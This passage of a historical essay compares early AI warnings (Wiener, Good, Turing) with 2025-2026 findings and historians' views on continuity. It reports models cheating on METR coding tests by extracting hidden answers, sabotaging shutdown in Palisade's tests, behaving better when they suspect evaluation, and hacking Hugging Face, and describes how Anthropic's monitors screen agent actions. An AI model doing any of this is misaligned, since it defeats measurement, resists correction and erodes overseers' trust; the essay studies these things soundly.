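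The early warnings still reached Amodei and colleagues indirectly, through works their paper cites. These include Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's book, both of which cite Good, and the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that begins with Wiener. Amodei and colleagues also described the problem of a machine cheating on its reward as a generalization of "wireheading", in which a machine interferes with its own reward signal, and credited Yudkowsky's institute with studying it. They thanked several people from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's circles for comments or discussions.

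"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distanced itself somewhat from discussions of superintelligence, which it described as unnecessary and said could lead to imprecise speculation. It reviewed considerable earlier machine learning research on unfamiliar surroundings and safe exploration, but less on wrong objectives. The paper thus joined a long technical tradition of work on unreliable systems to a newer discussion of goals. That discussion owed something to Good and Wiener, but the paper drew it mostly from writers of the previous ten years.

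### Collecting ancestors

Luke Muehlhauser was running Yudkowsky's institute when he posted his timeline, as lukeprog, in March 2012. The timeline covers Butler, Čapek, von Neumann, Turing, Good, Vinge and several less familiar authors, and four of its entries begin with works of fiction. Muehlhauser described many of the old ideas in new terms. For example, he identified a "treacherous turn" in a 1977 novel. This is Bostrom's name for the moment when a machine that has been hiding its intentions acts against people.

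One reader of the website doubted that the history was worth the effort. Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce hero worship and show how often people reach such ideas independently. He had also thought there was a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he reported finding none. His reply is good evidence that the people around him did not learn their arguments from this collection. The old texts may still have had an influence, because Vinge and others had already passed on Good's main point, and a reader who knows an idea secondhand will find nothing new in the original.

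Later lists look much like the timeline. In an academic volume of the same year, Muehlhauser and Salamon named Turing, Good, von Neumann and Vinge, and added Minsky and Solomonoff. Four of the five early names in Critch and Russell's 2023 list are on the timeline. The fifth is Wiener, whom Muehlhauser had left out. The overlap doesn't show that Critch and Russell used the timeline, since anyone who looks for early warnings will soon find Butler and Turing. But Wiener's absence in 2012 fits the evidence that Russell and his colleagues brought him into this literature later.

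### How AI safety became a field

Sociologists of science trace the field's origins differently, by studying how its members meet, find jobs and decide what counts as knowledge. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They date the rise of the AI safety community to the early 2000s. In their account, people interested in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) joined with effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, to form one community with shared values and methods. Large donations helped it grow, and its members spread its ideas as they took jobs in companies, universities and government.

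Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins the forums and goes to work on language models. If that path is typical, new members learn the concern from Bostrom and one another. The study explains well how the community sustains itself, but its four sites all date from after Yudkowsky and Bostrom had formed their views, so it can't show what those two had read in the 1990s.

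Other recent accounts also give the early texts a small role. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built a separate intellectual community outside the universities. *A genealogy of AI safety* provides a table of dated events, each with a primary source, and compares research and funding across lines of safety work. Some lines joined mainstream research, work on several dwindled, and funding often did not match scientific attention. That record looks more like a series of separate starts than a single line of descent.

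Critics of AI safety research sometimes accept that it descends from the early warnings. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* starts from Wiener's 1960 essay and then uses the work of Ahmed and colleagues to describe the present community.

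## Are the early concerns the same as today's?

People could have run into the problems Wiener and Good described without having read either of them. Findings from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to check this for four of the early concerns.

### Objectives that miss the point

Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose people had given it instead of the one they intended. Researchers now study a common form of this problem called specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated measure of success without achieving what its makers wanted. The summaries that won over hurried judges with invented quotations are an example.

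In June 2026, specification gaming spoiled a measurement. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, wanted to know how long a task OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol could manage. It used more than 100 coding tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as taking people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. The result of such a test is a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It is not the time for which the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The calculation fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

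chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1/2.

To fit the curve, the testers have to decide which attempts succeeded, and Sol often cheated. By cheating, METR means that a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment, or by a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as expected. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on what the testers did with those attempts:

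| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The gap is so wide because the success rate depends on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 12 hours, solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the testers discard those attempts. Only the 40% rate puts the horizon below 12 hours.

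METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

The cause of the trouble is close to a problem Samuel had guarded against, in which a scoring formula was perfectly consistent with itself but useless for choosing a move. Sol could similarly pass the test without solving the task. In both cases, the measure left out something its makers cared about.

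But Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions literally, and Sol didn't. On some of the tasks, it scored well by using methods that the written instructions ruled out. A user now states a purpose to a model that training has already rewarded for something else, perhaps for passing tests by any means that work. Wiener's advice to make sure of the purpose we put into the machine still applies, but better wording alone may not be enough to follow it.

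### Machines that help to build machines

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude, its language model, was doing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them under 542 headings. It then used Claude to investigate how people and machines did this work, and a separate Claude model to rate how automated it was.

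The ratings run from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (work that AI does entirely by itself). At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the model does most of the task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached this level by August, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. The AI evaluator may share any tendency Claude has to overrate its own contribution.

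Handing work to machines also does not necessarily speed up a company's progress. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a separate threshold for the pace of improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 and judged that it had not reached the threshold.

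That judgement lasted about three months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The reviewers calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it told investors that the company had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

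The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the 1.9 figure, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and models would have improved at about 1.18 times the earlier rate without it.

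These numbers could be quite inaccurate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

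Even a true doubling falls short of the explosion Good described, in which the yearly gain would itself keep growing. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20 every year, progress is faster but steady. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this distinction, since under it the company also considers whether the trend is likely to bring still greater acceleration. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself with little or no human help, less than a year away. The METR team saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that it had little confidence in that finding.

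Good's feedback loop is recognisably the one these people are trying to measure. The main difference is that in his argument an ultraintelligent machine takes over the designing, whereas people at Anthropic still mostly use Claude as an assistant. The remedies are also alike. Good wanted research that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt, and on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Good had no data, but Anthropic's announcement, like his argument, rests on a forecast about machines that don't exist yet.

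### Stopping a machine

Turing mentioned turning off the power, and Wiener in effect answered that people might not know when to do it. Good added in 1970 that a machine might arrange for operators who would leave it running.

Researchers can now test whether a model interferes with being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even when told to allow it, in up to 97% of trials in the worst cases. The rate varied greatly between models and changed with the wording and position of the instructions. The situations were artificial and nothing was at stake, so the tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

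Samuel would probably have objected that none of this proves the machine has a will. He would have had a point, because a model that has learned to finish its tasks could resist interruption without caring about its own survival. But Palisade found that language suggesting self-preservation affected the results, so learning to finish tasks may not fully explain them. Whether the machine has a will makes little difference to the person trying to switch it off, just as it made little difference to the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

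Wiener's point about speed has held up better than anything else in the early discussion of switches. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. No group of people could follow that, so software checks each action before it happens. Mint reports that this software blocked about one in 47,000 actions. A slower system goes through the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

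Only one or two records in every thousand are flagged, so a person sees about one record in one or two million. We can tell from the blocked actions that the monitor catches something, but not what it misses. Software now gives operators the information Wiener feared they would lack, but they have to trust the software.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is even closer to that of Wiener's driver, who sees the wall too late. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI could stop the training, but it learned only after the break-in that it needed to.

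### Seeing inside the machine

Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what went on inside it. The Mark I perceptron stored what it had learned in 512 motor-driven weights. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one weight per second, a person could read all of the perceptron's weights in under nine minutes, but reading Kimi K2's would take more than 31,000 years.

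Size makes the difficulty worse, but Rosenblatt had already met it in the perceptron.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in a trained network do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute network out of "features", parts that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and traced how these features affected one another on a given question. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

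Researchers looked at how a language model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, together giving 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. So a model's account of its own working may be a plausible story learned from human writing.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried. Even a question of a few dozen words took hours of human work to analyze, and the substitute model captured only part of what the original computed. An inspector therefore could not use the method to certify that a model has no dangerous behaviors.

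Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a source of information the pioneers didn't have. METR, for example, could read Sol's reasoning. OpenAI avoids training its models on whether this reasoning looks acceptable, because that might teach them to hide their intentions. Researchers still can't rely on such text completely, since a model that was asked how it had added 36 and 59 described carrying the one when it had used a different method.

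According to Zinner, Anthropic has also warned investors that as AI does more of the company's work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes" in a way that people may find difficult to understand and control. Kopec and Michie had earlier described similar confusion among the operators of an automated steel mill.

Turing's remark still describes trained machines accurately, but what it describes did not worry him or Rosenblatt and became a concern only later. Wiener came closer to today's concern in 1960, and Michie stated it explicitly in the 1980s.

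### Concerns without an early counterpart

Every test described so far assumes that a machine will behave in use as it does in the test, which researchers can no longer take for granted. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught models written principles against "covert actions", such as hiding or distorting information that a user needs, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

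Part of that improvement may not be real. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more often after the training. The researchers found that believing they were being tested made the models less likely to act covertly, and believing they were not made them more likely to. A low rate of covert actions in tests may therefore overstate how well the models will behave elsewhere.

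Sol cheated openly enough for people to notice. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. If a later model showed far fewer faults, the testers might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

The nearest early parallel is in Turing's 1950 paper. In his imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person, and Turing remarked that it would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy didn't give it away. But he imagined a programmer adding these mistakes so that the machine could play the game. He did not discuss a machine that recognised a safety test without anyone intending it to. Rosenblatt's perceptron could not have represented the difference between a test and ordinary use, and Samuel's program had no information about why anyone was playing against it.

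Misuse by ordinary people is also largely new. Wiener feared that rulers and factory owners would use machines against everyone else, which made sense when a computer filled a room and only large organisations could afford one. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. People also look for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. According to Zinner, Anthropic aims to become better at finding these than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes combined. A company with millions of customers can't use Herbert Simon's 1967 defence, because some of them are bound to be antagonistic.

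### Concerns that have faded or changed

Some early worries now look odd. Good, for example, worried that intelligent machines would cause overpopulation by abolishing disease. Turing spent as much of his 1951 broadcast on the humiliation of being surpassed by machines as on the danger. Humiliation still troubles people whose skills a machine has matched, but it rarely appears in safety research.

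Wiener feared that machines would learn from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. The concern has since shifted from how a machine learns to who makes the decision. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't settle how much those people may come to depend on a machine's advice.

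People still debate unemployment, though writers on AI safety often leave it to economists. Wiener thought first of factory workers and clerks. McCulloch's remark that the new revolution threatened "us, the thinkers" fits the language models of 2026 better, since much of what they do is writing and programming.

### A likeness in substance or in words?

The argument that the early concerns are really like today's is that both involve similar mechanisms. Wiener's war machine wins its game on points but loses the country. Roughly the same thing happened with Sol, with a coding test in place of the game and a test score in place of the points, except that the damage was to a measurement. Wiener's remedy of an expert critic also has a modern counterpart, since companies now train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. This remedy fails when the judges lack the time to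 check the answers, as his argument implies it would.

However, one can argue that readers in 2026 read most of the similarity into the early texts. When Wiener wrote of the purpose put into a machine, he could mean a formula or a rule for winning that somebody had written down, but nobody wrote down a purpose for Sol that included stealing the answers. Words such as "learning" also cover a wide range, from a program that adjusts 16 weights on features its author picked to a network trained on a large part of what people have written. Someone who knew only the early texts would have predicted machines that obey too literally, but probably not one that understands an instruction, breaks it, and behaves better when it suspects a test.

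Early and modern concerns can share a mechanism even though the machines have changed greatly, so the size of modern networks isn't by itself an objection. It matters more whether the early writer described a mechanism at all. Turing warned in 1951 that machines would outstrip us and take control, but he gave no mechanism beyond their being cleverer, so almost any later fear fits his warning. The objection about wording is therefore strong against Turing. It is weaker against Good, because his loop is specific enough for people to try to measure one, although his hope for a "docile" machine could mean nearly anything. The objection mostly fails against Wiener's argument about purposes, because he said what would go wrong and why learning would not fix it.

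## What do historians say about continuity?

Historians have written a good deal about early AI but very little about early warnings. Most study how researchers set up the field, funded it and decided who belonged. The claim that concerns about safety are "as old as the field" assumes that there was one field and that its members remembered what earlier members had said, and historians have found reasons to doubt both assumptions.

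### Who wrote the perceptron's history

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines the usual story that Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that perceptrons were a dead end, and that researchers sensibly gave them up. Olazaran, a sociologist who drew on interviews and letters, argues that this "official history" grew out of the success of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate encoded symbols by rules. The leaders of symbolic AI were setting up institutions and dividing up research money, and the story justified what they were doing. Olazaran found that specialists had read the same results in different ways. People rewrote the official history after neural networks came back in the late 1980s.

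Papert made fun of the standard version of the field's history in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert, by retelling it as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics. One daughter was natural and took after the brain, and the other was artificial.

Dobson and Mosteirin found a similar bias in Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), one of the first histories of AI. McCorduck gave Rosenblatt barely two pages and quoted an unnamed scientist who called him "a real medicine man". She relied heavily on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI.

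Danger plays no part in these scholars' explanations of how Rosenblatt and his machine lost their reputation. But their findings bear on whether later safety concerns grew out of earlier ones. For decades, newcomers learned a history in which the perceptron was a minor failure, so they had little reason to look up the 1959 text *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good's warning could have become hard to find without anyone wanting to hide it.

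Olazaran's argument is also a reason to be careful with the short histories that researchers in a successful field write about it. Safety researchers were still establishing their field when they began to list its predecessors, and Burden and colleagues wrote their history partly to emphasise the need for safety work. This may have affected which facts they chose, though it doesn't make those facts wrong.

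### Researchers who wanted to be surprised

The history of science journal *BJHS Themes* devoted a 2023 issue to AI. Its opening essay, *An introduction to the history of AI*, summarises Aaron Mendon-Plasek's study of three cases from the early 1950s. The researchers he studied thought that a learning machine should respond to unexpected or contradictory data with interpretations that might "complement, surprise or challenge human interpretations". They valued the machine because it could invent categories that people had not, and they did not promise objectivity.

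Benjamin Lindquist takes a similar view of neural networks in *Weird A.I* (2026). He argues that their designers deliberately pursued the uncanny and tried to make room for intuition, emotion and nonrational thought, while standard histories present computing as a project of calculation and control.

Neither Lindquist's abstract nor the journal's summary of Mendon-Plasek mentions safety, but the two studies suggest why so few people worked on the problem Wiener had warned of in 1950, that a learning machine might make decisions we would not have made. For the researchers Mendon-Plasek describes, this possibility made the machine worth building, so they had little reason to look for ways to prevent it. Turing, Rosenblatt and Good had all reacted calmly to the obscurity of a machine's workings, or even seen it as a good sign. Mendon-Plasek's three cases suggest that this attitude was common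 among early builders of learning machines, but they are too few to show how common.

The historian Jonnie Penn, in the same issue, thinks the dispute between supporters of symbolic AI and supporters of neural networks has distracted people from what the two sides shared. In Penn's view, both sides treated the mind as colonists treated inhabited land, as unclaimed territory, in this case for mathematics to occupy. The harm he describes is that companies take possession of what other people know. This is closer to Wiener's fear of factory owners than to anything in Wiener's 1960 article, and it is neither a reliability concern nor a control concern.

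### The break with cybernetics

John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from Wiener. In a book review that SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) reproduces, he wrote that he had wanted "to escape association with 'cybernetics'" because he thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. On another occasion, McCarthy said instead that he wanted a name that stated the goal openly, because he had been disappointed by the papers submitted to *Automata Studies*, a modestly titled book he had helped to edit.

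The historian Ronald Kline used unpublished archives to study the relations between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s, and found them complex, partly because cybernetics had no clear boundary. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Kline's later book on the subject, lists the many forms cybernetics took, including a field of study, a worldview, a buzzword and a fad.

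Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, dates the firmer break to the 1960s. In *Conjoined Twins*, the first of five columns on the history of AI in *Communications of the ACM*, he describes how the field's leaders "drew firm boundaries" that shut out topics inherited from cybernetics. He cites Newell's recollection that researchers working on continuous systems, such as neural networks, ended up in electrical engineering departments, while AI researchers ended up in computer science. He also cites a study showing that researchers often cited work on neural networks in the 1950s and early 1960s, but cited it much less than symbolic work in the 1970s and 1980s.

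Wiener's warnings may seem to have been lost in this break. The men who drew the boundaries had great influence over what students learned. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American AI laboratories, and all four were among the first 11 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 collection that early AI courses used as a textbook, opened with Turing's 1950 paper, in which he dismisses fear of thinking machines. Students could read the paper closely without learning that Turing said something more worrying on the radio a year later.

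But Wiener was hard to miss. He published his main warning in *Science* in 1960, five years after McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence", and Samuel answered him there. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where McCarthy and Minsky set up their AI laboratory in 1958. Weizenbaum, who worked at the same university, was still quoting him in 1976.

The break between AI and cybernetics also can't explain why researchers on Wiener's side of it were silent about his warnings. Rosenblatt and others who worked on neural networks had stayed close to cybernetics. If the break had cut AI off from the warnings, these researchers should have kept discussing them, but no one has found much sign that they did. Rosenblatt's two articles of 1958 don't cite Wiener.

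Wiener's mathematics had always spread more easily than his social views. One review of Kline's 2015 book *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age* mentions the boundary disputes between Wiener's socially ambitious cybernetics and the more technical information theory of Claude Shannon, who helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop. Personal quarrels made things worse when, in the early 1950s, Wiener abruptly stopped speaking to McCulloch and Pitts, the two people best placed to connect his ideas with neural networks.

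So the break made Wiener easier to ignore, but McCarthy and his colleagues could have read him whenever they liked.

The meaning of "the field" has also changed. According to Haigh, people who revived neural networks were until recently more likely to call their work machine learning than AI. The name "AI" returned in the 2020s for systems that descend from the perceptron. Someone who traces AI safety back to Dartmouth is therefore following the name through decades in which it mostly referred to machines that did not learn. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) points out that much of what Wiener would have called cybernetics now counts as AI. On that view, his warnings came from inside the field, because the field has since grown to include his subject.

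### A meeting on Lake Como

Historians have found one occasion when AI researchers met to discuss the dangers of their work. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) describes a 1972 conference on the "social implications of machine intelligence research". Ten researchers, including McCarthy, Donald Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. The villa belonged to the Rockefeller Foundation, which had also helped pay for the Dartmouth workshop.

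Powell found that they raised ethical questions and predicted risks, but put off addressing those risks until some uncertain time in the future. In the blunter words of the journal issue's introduction, they did "almost nothing" about the effects they foresaw.

The meeting came up again after the historian Jill Lepore asked in an essay why nobody had listened to warnings about AI. Michie's son Jonathan replied in a letter that his father's group had considered political tyranny, social coercion and the loss of human autonomy, according to a summary in AInauten's *Why the threat from the rampaging AI machine went ignored*. This is weaker evidence than Powell's research because it is a son's account, summarised by a news digest. If the summary is right, the group worried mainly about what governments might do with machines and less about machines that nobody could stop.

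Powell's findings are evidence that the field did not take up early safety concerns, because leading researchers had thought about the risks and still did no work on them. The delay can be defended, since the machines of 1972 could do very little and nobody knew what a dangerous one would look like, so it would have been hard to decide what to work on. Michie returned to the problem about ten years later, when he argued that people must be able to follow the rules a machine has learned.

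Haigh argues in his Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s, so a shortage of researchers doesn't explain the lack of work on safety. His February 2025 column, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, offers a possible explanation. After the first predictions failed, textbooks dropped the goal of a humanlike or superhuman mind. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, for example, proposed to make computers more useful and to understand the principles behind intelligence. Researchers who weren't trying to build a superhuman machine had little reason to worry about controlling one. This explanation doesn't fit everyone, since McCarthy never gave up the original goal.

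### The trouble with forerunners

Historians have a general objection to lists of early warnings. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the British historian Herbert Butterfield criticised colleagues who studied the past in terms of the present and picked out people who seemed to anticipate it. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem applied the same criticism to the history of science in 1968. He wrote that before joining two stretches of road end to end, we should make sure they belong to the same road. *An introduction to the history of AI* follows this tradition. It rejects what it calls "origin myths", such as the idea that Turing invented AI in 1950, and examines which separate histories people have grouped under one name.

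Someone who wants to show that AI safety is old starts with a present-day idea, looks for old sentences that resemble it, and ignores everything else. This method makes almost any past seem to contain a tradition. Haigh quotes the editors of a 1964 anthology, who claimed that more than 1,000 papers had appeared since 1950 on whether machines can think. A reader shown only ten warnings from those years wouldn't know that they equal about 1% of that number.

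Selective histories also make people look more isolated than they were. Weizenbaum exchanged letters with the social critic Lewis Mumford and belonged to a wider group of people who were uneasy about technology in general, but such histories often present him as a lone prophet.

The reply is that some claims need only one text. A single well-dated fossil proves that an animal was alive at a certain time, even if the collector threw away every other bone. Similarly, a dated warning proves that somebody had given it by then. Bias in choosing which texts to collect can mislead us about how common such warnings were, but it doesn't change what was written in 1959.

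Good's lecture of December 1958 is a fair test for both sides. For the historian, it is a typical case of selective quotation. The warning fills one short paragraph near the end of a long text on perceptrons, learning and the brain. People who quote it seldom mention the dates Good gave for an artificial brain, or his doubts about Rosenblatt's theorems. Lists of early warnings leave out Rosenblatt's own articles of the same year because they contain no warning to quote. Readers of these lists may think that people feared the perceptron from the start, although the whole literature of 1958 contains only one such paragraph, by a visiting statistician.

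The other side can answer that, whatever the context, Good named a cause, a possible harm and a condition for avoiding it in the paragraph IBM printed in June 1959. He went on developing the idea for specialists, so the paragraph was not a stray remark. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces Good's note that his essay on the ultraintelligent machine grew out of two talks, one of which he gave in January 1963 in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineers' meeting. Some AI researchers may therefore have heard the argument from Good himself.

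The reply shows that someone raised the concern early, but one paragraph can't show whether other people took it up. It also doesn't show that later safety work grew out of the lecture. Vinge quoted the 1965 essay, but nobody has yet shown that a later safety researcher learned anything from the lecture. Reading the whole text, as historians do, affects even the question of who raised the concern first. The quoted paragraph, under a title about perceptrons, looks like a warning about learning machines, but the argument in the full lecture doesn't depend on learning.

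### The engineers' line

Some scholars, such as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, see AI safety instead as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safe. The American engineer Nancy Leveson did much to bring this tradition to software. She argued that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and surroundings, rather than to any single part. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, partly because of errors in its software. An older model had one of the same errors but harmed nobody, because it had hardware locks that cut off the beam. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this difference in safety. In 2022 Roel Dobbe argued that people who work on AI should adopt Leveson's approach.

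The best argument for this ancestry is that it consists of methods people used, not just quotations. Engineers listed hazards, investigated accidents, and wrote standards that companies had to follow. There is also evidence that AI researchers read work on safety engineering, since Weld and Etzioni cited Leveson in 1994.

The connection was looser in 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" praised the engineers who had verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but described them as part of a neighbouring community that had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning. Engineers also need to know what they are guarding against, as Wiener had pointed out about failsafe devices. This is a bigger problem for control than for reliability, though it may not last. A 2025 report on how people might lose control of AI used Leveson's method of hazard analysis.

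Two historians in the *BJHS Themes* issue give a further reason for caution. Flora Lysen studied the reading of chest X-rays from the 1950s onwards. Researchers found that radiologists made a troubling number of mistakes, and that the same person might read the same X-ray differently on another day. This research on human error strengthened the case for using computers. Harry Law studied the Bell Laboratories group that trained neural networks to read handwritten numerals between 1986 and 1996. The group could present its error rates favourably by carefully choosing which samples to use for training and testing. An old paper that reports many error rates may therefore be an early work on safety, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad definition suggests, or it may have been written to promote a system.

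### What people use the ancestry for

Critics of research on existential risk say it gives too much attention to one kind of danger. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the unstated assumptions in writing on the subject. According to a summary by Human-IST (2026), they found that much of this writing treats AI speculatively and as if it were a person, and that little of it considers infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The review recommends paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is built into society.

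Critics say a long ancestry makes the problem worse because it presents a disputed opinion as the founders' considered judgement. Wiener is a good example. His 1948 warning was about lost jobs and concentrated power, so a history of AI and labour could also claim him as an ancestor, with an earlier date. But in their summary, Critch and Russell mention only his worry about giving machines the right purpose. Readers will naturally conclude that the founders feared loss of control above all, although Wiener, at least, feared several things.

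Critch and Russell can be defended on the grounds that they cited Wiener as a predecessor on their own subject and did not set out to cover all his work. The passages they rely on are genuine, and it would be odd to leave out his warning about control because he had also warned about jobs.

Haigh suspects a commercial motive behind the present alarm. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts, many of them senior managers, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Haigh calls the statement "critihype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that makes a technology sound more powerful than it is. He thinks the old name "artificial intelligence" helped make the warning persuasive. If people were told that large language models will kill us all, he writes, they would ask how, but everyone has seen artificial intelligences do it in films.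 His own worries are about energy use and a few very rich men with too much power.

This may fairly describe some who signed, though the signers also included academics with no AI company to promote. It fits the early warnings poorly, since Wiener had no computers to sell and IBM's own experts told the public in 1960 that there was nothing to fear.

Other writers use the same early warnings to make the fear look foolish. Freethink published its article on Wiener with Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about new technology. The article says Wiener "no doubt" influenced today's critics but offers no evidence. Readers may conclude that if people were already alarmed in 1960 and nothing terrible happened, they can ignore the alarm now. But a warning's age doesn't show whether it is right. Wiener and Good were mostly writing about machines that nobody had built yet, so the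 lack of a disaster in the 1960s is weak evidence either way.

Cybernetic Forests' *We Need To Come Back From The Future* asks whether Wiener would have joined today's longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, but doesn't settle the question. The essay quotes a passage in which he imagines a danger to the human race that is "remote but terminal". Taken alone, this could come from a recent book on existential risk. In the same passage, Wiener recommends "a very careful study of society", not of machines, as a way to notice such a danger in time.
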